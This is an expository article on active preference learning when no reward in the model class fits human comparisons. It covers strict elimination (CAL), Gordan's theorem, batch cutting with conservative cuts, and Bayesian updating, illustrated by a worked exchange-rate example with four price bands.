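# What Active Preference Learning Converges to When No Reward in the Model Class Matches Human Judgements

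## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what it means that no reward fits

Active preference learning is a way to find out what a person wants by asking for comparisons. A program, called the learner, shows the person two outcomes and asks which is better. From a series of answers, it works out a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better. The method is "active" because the learner chooses which pairs to show. Roboticists use it to teach machines to drive or move in ways people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers of large language models also fit reward functions to human comparisons, then train the model to score well on them.

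The learner picks a reward function from a set of candidates fixed in advance, called the reward class. If some candidate agrees with all of the person's judgements, the learner only has to find it with few questions. If none does, the learner still returns a reward, and more answers will not add one that fits to the class. Which reward it returns then depends on how it treats answers that contradict a candidate and on which questions it asked.

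### A reward as a classifier of pairs

A reward function r predicts, for any pair A and B, that the person prefers A when r(A) exceeds r(B). When used for comparisons, it is therefore a classifier whose input is a pair and whose label is the winner. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) treats reward learning for language models this way. This is useful because the theory of active learning for classifiers is older than reward learning from human feedback, and part of it deals with the case where no classifier in the model class is right.

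Much of the work on active preference learning uses linear rewards. A list of numbers φ(A), the features, describes each outcome, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(A) = w·φ(A). Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, spell out what follows. The condition r(A) > r(B) is the same as

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0,

so the predicted answer is just the sign of a weighted sum of feature differences. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer, so only their proportions matter. There is also a geometric picture, which *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses: each answer cuts the space of possible weights in two with a plane through the origin, and an answer free of error leaves one half standing.

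The smallest interesting case has two features. Someone offers the person one unit of a good in return for t units of another. Accepting has features (1, −t) and refusing has features (0, 0), so a linear reward favours accepting when w₁ − w₂t > 0. If both weights are positive, this means t < w₁/w₂. This ratio is the exchange rate, written w. Only w affects the choice, so the reward class is the set of thresholds on t, where a reward with exchange rate w favours accepting when t is below w and refusing when t is above it.

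Researchers know that assuming a linear reward is a convenience. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) called the assumption very limiting but acknowledged that active learning commonly needs it to scale. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses a linear reward and assumes access to a set of candidate features, which may be written by an engineer or proposed by a language model.

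### Why the learner chooses the questions

Collecting human answers costs money and tests people's patience. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, studied simulated driving, where people find it hard to demonstrate the behaviour they want and even harder to score it numerically. Their system built each comparison so that the answer would rule out as much of the space of candidate reward weights as possible, and it converged faster than methods that did not choose their questions. Working with language models, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat the results of fixed ways of collecting comparisons with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

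The exchange rate shows why a learner that chooses its questions needs fewer of them. Suppose the person accepts every price below a single cut-off and refuses every price above it. The learner asks about the median price. Acceptance settles every lower price and refusal settles every higher one, so the learner next asks about the middle of the prices that remain. This is binary search. To bring the share of wrong predictions down to ε, a learner that asks about random prices needs roughly 1/ε answers, while binary search needs about log(1/ε). Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example where random questions would take a million answers and binary search takes about 20.

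All of that saving comes from inferring answers instead of asking for them. When the person says "yes" at one price, the learner assumes they would say "yes" at every lower price. This inference is sound if the person has a single cut-off, but otherwise it may be wrong, and binary search does not check it.

### Measuring how badly a reward fits

How often a reward disagrees with a person depends on which pairs of outcomes we count. The comparison distribution, D, is the probability distribution over pairs on which we measure agreement. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines it for a data set as the frequency with which each pair appears, whichever side won. An active learner deliberately asks about an unrepresentative selection of pairs, which does not follow D, so D has to represent the comparisons that ultimately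 matter.

The disagreement of a reward r with the person is

err(r) = the probability, for a pair drawn from D, that r and the person give different answers.

The best-in-class reward is the member of the class with the smallest err. Its own disagreement is the misfit rate,

ν = min err(r), over all r in the reward class,

and the excess disagreement of any other reward is what it adds to that:

ε(r) = err(r) − ν.

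A learning problem is realizable if some reward in the class agrees with every judgement the person gives, in which case ν = 0. Otherwise the problem is misspecified, meaning that every reward in the class disagrees with at least one judgement.

The version space is the set of rewards the learner has not yet discarded. The disagreement region is the set of pairs on which at least two of those rewards predict different answers. In the exchange rate example, a person might accept a price of 3 and refuse a price of 8. If the learner takes both answers at face value, the version space is then all exchange rates from 3 to 8, and the disagreement region is all prices between 3 and 8. Such a learner would gain nothing from asking about a price of 2, because every remaining exchange rate predicts that the person will accept.

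A learner that takes answers at face value follows strict elimination, discarding a reward as soon as it contradicts one answer. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, explain why this rule depends on realizability, the assumption that some candidate is perfect. Under that assumption, a single contradicted answer is enough to rule a candidate out, however the learner chose the question. Without a perfect candidate, a reward that does badly on the pairs the learner asked about may still be the best one over D. Agnostic active learning covers this case. It guarantees that the learned reward's disagreement exceeds that of the best member of the class by at most a chosen ε, without assuming that any member is correct.

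### Three reasons why no reward fits

How to respond to a misfit rate above zero depends on whether it comes from a reward class that is too limited, answers to the same comparison that vary, or cyclic judgements, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A class is too limited when it lacks a feature the person uses, or a way of combining features. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. A person might give more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient is young, an interaction that a plain weighted sum cannot express. Or the person might care only whether a patient is over 50, or use information that the program does not record. Judgements like these can be orderly, and a larger class would fit them. *The Representation-Rationalizability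 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a small numerical example in which two responses differ only in a feature that is not an input to the reward. The reward must score them equally and so predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred, although the annotators taken together prefer one of them with probability two-thirds.

Answers may also vary from one asking to the next, as some participants' did when a kidney-allocation study repeated its questions. If a person picks A over B on a share p of the occasions, then any reward whatever, from any class, disagrees with the person on that pair at least min(p, 1 − p) of the time. The vocabulary is slippery here. Zhao and Jun call their setting realizable even though their answers are random, because they assume a true reward that fixes the probability of each answer, usually through the logistic formula

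probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Under the stricter definition above, such a problem is already misspecified. But if the true reward is in the class and the person picks the truly better outcome more than half the time on every pair, the true reward is still best in class, and the randomness only raises ν. A missing feature can also change which reward is best in class.

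The remaining case is cyclic judgements. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a matching reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). No numbers satisfy this, so no reward fits, however many features it has. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

Dong and colleagues give a formula that splits the loss of a learned reward into three parts: loss that would remain even if one knew every answer's probability, loss from distinctions the features miss, and loss from preferences that no single scale can reproduce. They use a logarithmic loss rather than a count of disagreements, and their cycles come from pooling many annotators, so the result does not carry over directly to one person's judgements. It still gives a reason to doubt that adding features will cure misfit. Finer features reduce the loss from missed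 distinctions, but they also split outcomes that the reward used to treat as the same, and the new comparisons can contain cycles that were not visible in the coarser description.

The misfit rate ν does not by itself make any of these distinctions. Balcan and colleagues guarantee a result under arbitrary "noise", which includes a mismatch between class and target, randomness, and even answers from an adversary. The guarantee is therefore very general, but a learner who knows only ν cannot tell whether a better class would help.

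### The exchange-rate example with a misfit

In the next case, no single exchange rate reproduces the person's judgements. The prices on offer fall into four bands, numbered from lowest to highest, which hold 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent of the comparisons. Within each band, the comparisons are spread evenly. The person accepts every price in band 1, refuses every price in band 2, accepts the lower half of band 3 and refuses all higher prices.

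| Prices | Share of comparisons | Person | w at the lower edge of band 2 | w in the middle of band 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | 45% | accepts | accept | accept |
| Band 2 | 5% | refuses | refuse | accept (wrong) |
| Band 3, lower half | 2.5% | accepts | refuse (wrong) | accept |
| Band 3, upper half | 2.5% | refuses | refuse | refuse |
| Band 4 | 45% | refuses | refuse | refuse |
| **Disagreement** | | | **2.5%** | **5%** |

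An exchange rate at the lower edge of band 2 errs only on the lower half of band 3, which is 2.5 percent of comparisons. No other exchange rate does better, so this one gives the best-in-class reward, and ν is 2.5 percent. An exchange rate in the middle of band 3 gets that half-band right but errs on all of band 2, which is 5 percent of comparisons, so its excess disagreement is 2.5 percent. Disagreement is higher on both sides of this point, reaching 7.5 percent at the boundary between bands 2 and 3 and at the lower edge of band 4. The middle of band 3 is therefore a local minimum, where a small step in either direction makes the fit worse even though a better exchange rate lies further down.

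The four groups, their sizes and the two error rates come from Dasgupta's survey. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) had already used the same data set in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*. Interpreting the data as prices is new here, as is the exact placement of the accepted and refused prices, which reproduces the survey's two error rates.

Nothing in the example is random, and a missing feature can be enough to explain why no linear reward fits. Suppose that all the offers in band 2 come from a supplier the person distrusts, and that the program does not record suppliers. A linear reward with an added feature for that supplier, given a large enough negative weight, reproduces every answer. Its exchange rate is the middle of band 3, the value that fits worse without the feature.

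This line of prices poses a problem for each method of coping with misfit. Strict elimination needs a rule for what remains once the person has contradicted the best exchange rate, which happens with the first question in the lower half of band 3. For a Bayesian learner, which gives each exchange rate a probability and revises it after every answer, we need to show that the probabilities concentrate at the lower edge of band 2 even though the learner picks questions where it is uncertain rather than where they are most common under D. For a learner that discards rewards only on statistical evidence, we need to know how many answers it needs, and at which prices, before discarding is safe. A learner that allows for the class being wrong needs evidence that it is, and in this example it has to get that evidence by asking questions in two narrow bands that together hold a tenth of the comparisons.

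## Discarding every reward that contradicts an answer

If the problem is realizable, strict elimination never discards the correct reward, whichever questions the learner asks. The learner therefore does not need to estimate how often people make mistakes, and can choose the questions that shorten the search most.

### Asking only where the surviving rewards disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, built an active learner on this rule. Dasgupta nicknamed it CAL, after their initials. They wrote about classifiers in general. For rewards, CAL works like this:

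1. Start with the whole reward class as the version space.
2. Draw a pair of outcomes from the comparison distribution, without yet asking the person about it.
3. Check whether any two rewards in the version space predict different answers for this pair.
4. If they do, ask the person, and discard every reward that predicted the other answer.
5. If they do not, skip the question and record the shared prediction as if the person had given it.
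6. Go back to step 2.

The method suits problems where pairs are easy to get and answers are hard to get, since the learner may look through many pairs before it finds a useful one to ask about. Dasgupta describes a way to avoid storing the version space. The learner tries to fit a reward to all the recorded answers plus "A is better", then tries again with "B is better" instead. If both attempts succeed, the surviving rewards don't all rank the pair the same way, so the learner requests an answer.

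CAL also lets the learner bound its error at every stage without setting aside any answers for testing. The correct reward always survives, so any other surviving reward can differ from it only inside the disagreement region. As Cohn and colleagues point out, the error of every surviving reward is therefore at most the probability that a random pair falls in this region.

CAL can need exponentially fewer answers than random questioning. According to Dasgupta's survey, bringing the error down to ε takes at least on the order of d/ε answers to random questions, where d measures how rich the class is. CAL takes about θ·d·log(1/ε), where θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how fast the disagreement region shrinks as the version space closes in on the best reward. When θ is moderate, the gap is as large as the one between random questions and binary search, although CAL doesn't look for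 the most informative question. Cohn and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained neural networks to imitate a threshold rule with 25 inputs. The error fell almost exponentially as the number of answers grew when they used their approximation to CAL, but roughly in proportion to one over the number of answers when they used random questions.

The same idea works for comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, consider n objects at known points in a space of d dimensions and a person who prefers objects closer to some unknown ideal point. Linear rewards are a special case. Their algorithm takes the objects in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers leave the result open. Once it has ranked k objects, the chance that a comparison with a new object is still open is only on the order of 1/k². There are k such comparisons,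 so placing the new object takes about 1/k questions on average. Summed over all n objects, this gives a multiple of log n, or about d·log n questions in total. A learner that picks pairs at random has to ask almost all of the n(n − 1)/2 possible questions to determine the ranking. The d·log n figure is only an average, and in two or more dimensions some arrangements of the objects can force any learner to ask at least n − 1 questions.

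This is a very good method for someone who trusts both the reward class and the answers. It finds the right reward whatever order the questions are asked in, and the learner can use its running guarantee to know when to stop.

### Why the version space does not empty

Suppose now that no reward in the class fits. We might expect the learner to notice. Every reward contradicts some judgement, so it seems that enough questions would discard them all and leave an empty set. But a learner that asks one question at a time, always from the disagreement region, never reaches that point. The proof takes two lines:

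- For any question in the disagreement region, at least one surviving reward predicts each of the two answers.
- Whichever answer the person gives, the rewards that predicted it survive.

Each question also removes at least one reward. If the class holds N rewards, the learner stops after at most N − 1 questions. At that point, at least one reward is left, and all the remaining rewards agree about every pair. The proof assumes nothing about the person, so the learner would finish with a reward that agrees with all the answers even if they came from coin tosses.

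So the surviving reward's agreement with every collected answer is no evidence that it is right, because a person whose judgements it reproduces without error could have given the same answers. The running upper limit on the error also fails. Once the surviving rewards agree everywhere, the disagreement region is empty and the limit is zero, but the true disagreement with the person's judgements is at least ν.

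Suppose each outcome is written as (rain, umbrella), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A person prefers (1,1) to (1,0), because an umbrella is useful in the rain, and prefers (0,0) to (0,1), because it is a nuisance when dry. A linear reward w₁·rain + w₂·umbrella needs w₂ > 0 to fit the first judgement and w₂ < 0 to fit the second, so none fits both. Nor does any other additive reward, meaning one that scores each feature separately and adds the scores. If the learner asks about rain first, it keeps only rewards with w₂ > 0. Every remaining reward is then higher with an umbrella in dry weather too, so the learner never asks about dry weather. If it asks about dry weather first, it keeps only rewards with w₂ < 0 and never asks about rain. The order of the questions alone determines which of the two comparisons it gets wrong.

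The set can empty only when the learner asks a question whose answer the survivors already agree on. Several common practices have this effect:

- Random questions often fall outside the disagreement region.
- In a batch chosen all at once, an early answer may settle a later question that the learner asks anyway.
- A repeated question is always outside the region, because every survivor agrees with the first answer, so a changed answer discards them all.
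- An audit deliberately puts questions to the person that the learner thinks it has already settled.

These are exactly the questions that CAL skips to save effort. The saving and the failure to notice a contradiction have the same cause.

With infinitely many rewards, the proof still holds after any finite number of questions, but the set of remaining rewards can be empty in the limit. Suppose the person accepts a price of exactly 5 and refuses anything higher, and that an exchange rate of w counts as refusing a price of w. The learner gets an acceptance at 5, then refusals at 5.1, 5.01, 5.001 and so on. After any finite number of these answers, some exchange rates just above 5 remain, but none fits the whole infinite sequence. This doesn't affect a learner that eventually stops asking.

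Even a reward fitted to human judgements can contradict many of them. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of their algorithm on human ratings of how similar 100 audio signals sound. When they placed the signals in a space fitted to those same ratings, distances in that space still disagreed with 23 percent of the comparisons in two dimensions and 21 percent in three. These figures do not separate raters' mistakes from judgements that no such space can represent. For each undecided comparison, the algorithm took a vote over related ones, so no single answer was final. After asking for about a sixth of the human comparisons, it disagreed with 31 percent of them in two dimensions and 29 percent in three. That is a reasonable result given the misfit, and it depended on not discarding every reward that contradicted an answer.

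### The exchange rates under strict elimination

In the example with four price bands, the person accepts band 1, refuses band 2, accepts the lower half of band 3 and refuses everything above that. Each exchange rate sets a cut-off price, so answers contradict each other only if the person accepts a higher price than one they refused. This requires a refusal in band 2 and an acceptance in the lower half of band 3.

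A learner that asks about random prices hits band 2 with probability 0.05 and the lower half of band 3 with probability 0.025. On average it waits 20 questions for the one and 40 for the other. The average wait until it has seen both is

1/0.05 + 1/0.025 − 1/0.075 ≈ 47 questions,

where the last term removes the stretch before either arrives, which the first two terms count twice. The version space is then empty and the learner has no reward to return. The timing varies a lot. After 20 random questions, the chance that the set has emptied is only about 25 percent, and after 100 there is still a chance of about 8 percent that every answer fits some exchange rate.

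CAL receives the same random stream of prices but skips those whose answers it has already inferred. Band 2 and the lower half of band 3 stay in the disagreement region until a price from one of them arrives. If a price from band 2 comes first, the person refuses it, and the learner infers that they refuse all higher prices, so it never asks about the lower half of band 3. It then converges to the lower edge of band 2, which is the best-in-class exchange rate. If a price from the lower half of band 3 comes first, the person accepts it, and the learner infers that they accept everything in band 2. It then converges to the middle of band 3.

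Band 2 holds twice as many comparisons, so the learner has a 2/3 chance of ending at the best exchange rate and a 1/3 chance of ending at the one with 5 percent disagreement. Asking more questions does not improve these odds. The average disagreement is 3.3 percent, compared with a misfit rate of 2.5 percent.

That error is mild, but a learner that selects more informative questions can do much worse. Suppose instead that the person accepts all prices below the 90th percentile, except for a narrow band around the median that holds 0.1 percent of comparisons. The best exchange rate is wrong only on that band. Binary search queries the median first, gets a refusal and discards every exchange rate above it. It ends up wrongly refusing about 40 percent of all offers. CAL on a random stream makes this mistake only if a price from the narrow band arrives before any accepted price above it, which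 happens about once in 400 runs. A tiny misfit can therefore cause a very large error if the learner's questions land on it, which Balcan and colleagues say is common because the most informative questions tend to have the least reliable answers.

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, call version-space methods brittle because one mishap, such as a modelling failure, can exclude the best candidate forever. They also warn that the answers such a learner collects are hard to reuse with a different class, because the learner chose its questions using the old one. In the price example, suppose an engineer later suspects that suppliers matter and adds the missing feature for the distrusted supplier, whose offers make up band 2. In the one-third of runs that ended in the middle of band 3, the learner never asked about any offer from that supplier.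 Worse, if it kept its inferred answers, its records contain acceptances that the person never gave. The larger class contains a reward that fits perfectly, but the old data are evidence against it.

### An exact test for contradictions

For linear rewards, a classical theorem tells us exactly when a set of answers leaves no reward standing. For each answer, let z be the features of the preferred outcome minus the features of the other one. A weight vector w fits the answer if w·z > 0. Gordan's theorem, as stated in *Gordan's Theorem* (2013), in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, concerns any matrix A and holds that exactly one of two systems has a solution: Ax < 0, or Aᵀy = 0 with y ≥ 0 and y ≠ 0. If we make −z the row of A for each answer, this becomes a choice between two possibilities:

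- some w fits every answer, or
- there are multipliers yᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, such that Σ yᵢzᵢ = 0.

In the second case, if we count each answer yᵢ times, the preferred outcomes and the rejected outcomes have the same total features. Any linear reward gives the two totals the same score, but a reward that fit every answer would score the preferred total higher, so no linear reward fits. The two umbrella judgements give z = (0, 1) and z = (0, −1), which cancel with multipliers of 1.

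The price example needs one more constraint. Suppose the person accepts a price of 6 and refuses a price of 5. The differences, (1, −6) and (−1, 5), add up to (0, −1) rather than zero, so a linear reward could still fit, but only one that favours paying more. We rule this out by requiring w₂ > 0, which adds the row z = (0, 1) to the test. The three rows now sum to zero, so no linear reward satisfies them all. With d features, any contradiction can be shown with at most d + 1 rows, so the conflicting answers can be a very small part of the data.

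Gordan's theorem also explains why CAL never encounters a contradiction. If one more answer would complete a cancelling sum, the earlier answers already imply the opposite answer, so CAL records the opposite answer and continues.

The inequality must be strict. If we require only w·z ≥ 0, then w = 0 satisfies every constraint, because it gives all outcomes the same score. The version space then never empties, even with random questions, repeats and audits, so a nonempty version space is no evidence that a reward in the class matches the human judgements.

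### Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies elimination to neural-network rewards for simulated robots. The learner keeps an ensemble of 16 reward networks that agree with the answers so far. A planner uses the average of their rewards to produce motions. The learner then searches for pairs of motion segments on which the networks disagree, normally requiring at least five of the 16 to differ from the rest. Once it has ten such pairs, the person judges them all, and the learner discards every network that contradicts any of the ten answers.

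The learner cannot list every network that agrees with all the answers, so it searches for some of them. It scores each network with a smooth approximation of the number of answers the network agrees with, and adjusts the network's parameters to raise that score. It then applies the exact rule, discarding networks that contradict any answer and replacing them with slightly altered copies of those that pass.

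Xie and colleagues prove that if the true reward is in the class and every answer is correct, the number of questions needed grows roughly with log(1/ε), as it does for CAL. They also prove how badly the method fails when either condition doesn't hold. One false answer in a batch removes the true reward permanently, because the learner never adds rewards back to the set.

Batching changes the argument about whether the set of remaining rewards can become empty. The learner picks all ten questions before it sees any answer, so the person can give two answers that no reward satisfies together. If both umbrella questions are in the same batch, their answers eliminate every additive reward that makes a strict prediction about them. But Xie and colleagues use the weaker inequality, which keeps any network that scores the preferred motion at least as high as the other. A network with constant output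 is therefore never eliminated. It also has zero error under the measure in their theorem, which counts only answers that a network strictly contradicts. In practice the search is unlikely to find such a network, because the smooth approximation gives it only half a vote per answer. Formally, though, the set always contains it, so the learner can never detect that the class is wrong by finding the set empty.

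To cope with false answers, they introduce a conservative cut. The user chooses a level γ, an upper estimate of the share of false answers in a batch. From a batch of N answers, the learner keeps every network that agrees with at least (1 − γ)N of them, rounded down. With ten answers and γ = 0.2, the learner keeps any network that contradicts no more than two. If no batch contains more false answers than γ allows for, the true reward survives every cut. The bound on the number of questions assumes that all answers are true. When some are false, no comparable bound limits how many wrong rewards survive with the true one.

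In the experiments, a program ranked motions by a known reward in place of a person, and the experimenters flipped a random selection of its answers in each batch. For comparison, they fitted an ensemble of three networks to all the answers with the logistic formula, following an earlier system called PEBBLE. The table gives the average score over five runs on three standard control tasks, measured by the known reward, where higher is better. The second column shows the planner's score when it uses the known reward directly.

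| Task | Known reward | Logistic fit, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Logistic fit, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

With correct answers the two methods are close on the first two tasks. With 30 percent errors, the logistic fit loses 38 percent of its score on the walking task and batch cutting loses 9 percent. Batch cutting also came out ahead on two tasks with a robotic hand and one in which a four-legged robot rears up. It was not immune to errors there, since the four-legged robot's score fell from −44 to −76, against −31 with the known reward. (The paper gives the error rate for these three tasks as 20 percent in one place and 10 percent in another.)

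The conservative cut accounts for much of this. On the walking task with a 20 percent error rate, performance dropped sharply when the experimenters set γ to zero. Setting it to 30 percent, above the true rate, did little harm, although Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more questions in general.

These results are good, but they cover only one kind of problem. Each known reward is a short formula in quantities the networks receive as inputs, so some network in the class should come close to it. The errors are random, and in the main comparisons γ equals their true rate. None of the tasks involves a person whose judgements follow a pattern the class cannot express.

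### The conservative cut when no reward is correct

When the class contains no correct reward, true and false answers can no longer be clearly separated. The closest substitute is to check whether the best-in-class reward survives, which it does if it never contradicts more answers in a batch than γ permits. A small misfit rate seems to make survival likely, since a reward that disagrees with the person on 2.5 percent of comparisons should rarely contradict three answers out of ten.

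But the learner draws its batches only from the disagreement region, and the misfit can be concentrated there. In the example with four price bands, suppose the surviving exchange rates run from the lower edge of band 2 to the middle of band 3. The disagreement region is then band 2 and the lower half of band 3, which together hold 7.5 percent of comparisons. The best exchange rate is wrong on the lower half of band 3, which holds a third of the region's comparisons.

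If the learner draws ten prices from this region in proportion to how common they are, the best exchange rate contradicts 3.3 answers on average. With γ = 0.2 it can contradict at most two, so it has about a 30 percent chance of surviving the batch. The exchange rate in the middle of band 3 is wrong on two-thirds of the region and survives less than 1 percent of the time. Exchange rates between these two do no better than whichever of the two is closer. A single batch therefore leaves no exchange rate in about 70 percent of cases, even though the cut allows 20 percent errors and the misfit rate is 2.5 percent.

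A larger γ makes the best exchange rate more likely to survive, but it also slows the learner down. If the cut permits five contradictions in ten answers, the best exchange rate survives such a batch with probability 92 percent, but the one in the middle of band 3 also survives about a fifth of the time. To choose γ well, the user would have to know how much misfit the current disagreement region contains, and this changes as the region shrinks. The difficulty comes from holding every reward to a fixed limit on contradictions. Statistical rules avoid it by comparing each reward's errors with those of other rewards.

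Another response is to treat the failure as information about the model class. Some of the same researchers did this a year earlier in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A person corrects a robot by nudging it in some direction, and the method treats the model class as wrong if the robot has not succeeded after a precomputed number of corrections.

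## Bayesian updating and questions aimed at uncertainty

After each answer, a Bayesian learner raises the probability of the rewards that predicted the answer well and lowers the probability of the others. It does not discard a reward that an answer contradicts, so later answers can raise that reward's probability again. For its next question, the learner chooses the pair of outcomes on which its probabilities are most divided. In the example with four price bands, such a learner can still settle on an exchange rate with twice the minimum disagreement and stay there no matter how many answers it collects.

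### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

To update its probabilities, the learner needs to know how likely each answer would be if a given reward were the true one. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the logistic formula for the probability of each answer and multiplies the difference in reward by a number, β. This number says how reliably the person picks the outcome with the higher reward. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the model approaches a person who never slips. The model is still standard: Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use it to train neural-network rewards. Bayes' rule turns it into an update:

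P(r | answer) ∝ P(answer | r) · P(r).

For the exchange rates, it helps to fix a price scale. Let each unit of price hold one percent of the comparisons, so that band 1 runs from 0 to 45, band 2 from 45 to 50, band 3 from 50 to 55 and band 4 from 55 to 100. The best-in-class exchange rate is then 45, and the one in the middle of band 3 is 52.5. With β = 1, the chance that a person with exchange rate w accepts a price t is

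P(accept t | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − w)).

If w is 50, the person accepts a price of 49 with probability 73 percent and a price of 45 with probability 99.3 percent. A refusal at 49 therefore multiplies the weight of w = 50 by 0.27, whereas strict elimination would multiply it by zero.

The model treats every contradiction as an independent slip, which is most likely when the two outcomes are nearly equal in reward. The person in the example refuses everything in band 2 every time, a pattern that no values of w and β can describe.

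### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh and colleagues' driving system chose its questions by volume removal, where "volume" means probability that has not yet been cut away. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, state the rule as choosing the pair that maximises

min { E[1 − P(A wins | w)], E[1 − P(B wins | w)] },

where w is now the full list of weights and E averages over the learner's current probabilities. The first term is the volume that goes if the person picks A, and the second is the volume that goes if the person picks B. The two add up to one, so the smaller of them is largest when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

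A greedy learner, which picks one question at a time, does nearly as well as one that plans the whole sequence. Sadigh and colleagues proved that it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. The proof assumes that answers follow the logistic formula. The guarantee also covers only the volume removed, and a learner can remove nearly all of it while keeping the wrong part.

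Volume removal has a flaw even when the model class contains the right reward. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that showing the person two identical outcomes is an optimal question under this rule. The learner is then as unsure as possible of the answer, but it learns nothing from it. They argue that the rule works in practice only because the search for a question usually stops at a local optimum that is more useful than this one. The same problem appears in a milder form when a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

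Their replacement is information gain. The learner picks the question Q whose answer q maximises

H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward, in other words how hard the person finds the question. Two identical outcomes score one bit on each term, for a gain of zero. Zhou and Biyik call information gain the state of the art for rewards with few parameters.

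Information gain does avoid questions that are needlessly hard. But for exchange rates, it ends up asking almost the same questions as volume removal. Once the learner is fairly sure of w, the expected gain from asking about a price is approximately

½ · Var(w) · β² · p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted chance of acceptance. This is largest at p = ½, which is the price equal to the current estimate. Both rules therefore send the learner to the price where it expects the person to be indifferent.

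### Where the posterior goes when the questions are fixed

Suppose first that the learner does not choose its questions, and that each one is an independent draw from a fixed distribution Q. If the person prefers A to B with probability p and a reward predicts probability s, the Kullback-Leibler divergence for that pair is

p·log(p/s) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

The divergence is zero when s equals p and grows without limit as the probability the reward assigns to an answer the person does not give approaches 1. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when no member of a class is right, the posterior (the learner's probabilities after seeing the answers) concentrates on the members with the smallest average divergence under Q.

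Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version with a convergence rate. After n answers, any closed set of rewards that excludes the best-fitting ones has a total posterior probability of roughly e^(−ρn) or less, where ρ is the gap between the smallest divergence inside the set and the smallest in the whole class. They assume that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, that predictions vary continuously with them, that the prior density is nowhere close to zero, and that the ratio between predicted and true probabilities stays within limits. Under these conditions the Bayesian learner converges quickly, but to a reward that depends on Q.

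Even if Q is the comparison distribution D, this reward need not be best in class. With a logistic model, the best-fitting exchange rate predicts the right overall share of acceptances. The person accepts 47.5 percent of offers (all of band 1 and half of band 3), so the posterior concentrates at w = 47.5, in the middle of band 2. That exchange rate wrongly predicts acceptance at prices from 45 to 47.5 and refusal at prices from 50 to 52.5. Its disagreement is 5 percent, against a misfit rate of 2.5 percent. A Bayesian learner that asks random questions therefore doesn't converge to the best-in-class reward here, because the divergence penalises confident errors more heavily, while the misfit rate counts all errors equally.

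If two rewards fit equally well, the posterior may not settle. Esponda and Pouzo describe Berk's example of a fair coin and a learner who believes that the probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. On average, the tosses favor neither value, so the log of their odds is a random walk with no drift. The learner never stops swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

### Two self-confirming limits

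When the learner aims its questions at its own uncertainty, Q changes with the posterior. We can follow this change one answer at a time in the exchange-rate example.

After n questions close to the current estimate, the log of the posterior is roughly a parabola with curvature nβ²/4. An answer at the estimate tilts the parabola by β/2, upwards for an acceptance and downwards for a refusal, so it moves the estimate by about

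(β/2) / (nβ²/4) = 2/(βn).

The steps get smaller, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the estimate can travel any distance as long as the answers keep pushing the same way. Which way they push depends on where the estimate is:

| Current estimate | Person's answer at that price | Estimate moves |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | accepts | up |
| 45 to 50 | refuses | down |
| 50 to 52.5 | accepts | up |
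| Above 52.5 | refuses | down |

The estimate can settle at 45 or 52.5. At either value, the person accepts prices just below the estimate and refuses those just above it, as an exchange rate equal to the estimate predicts. Each value is a self-confirming limit, a belief that leads the learner to ask only questions whose answers support it. One has 2.5 percent disagreement and the other 5 percent. The answers also balance at exactly 50, but there the person refuses the lower prices and accepts the higher ones, so any small shift moves the estimate further from 50.

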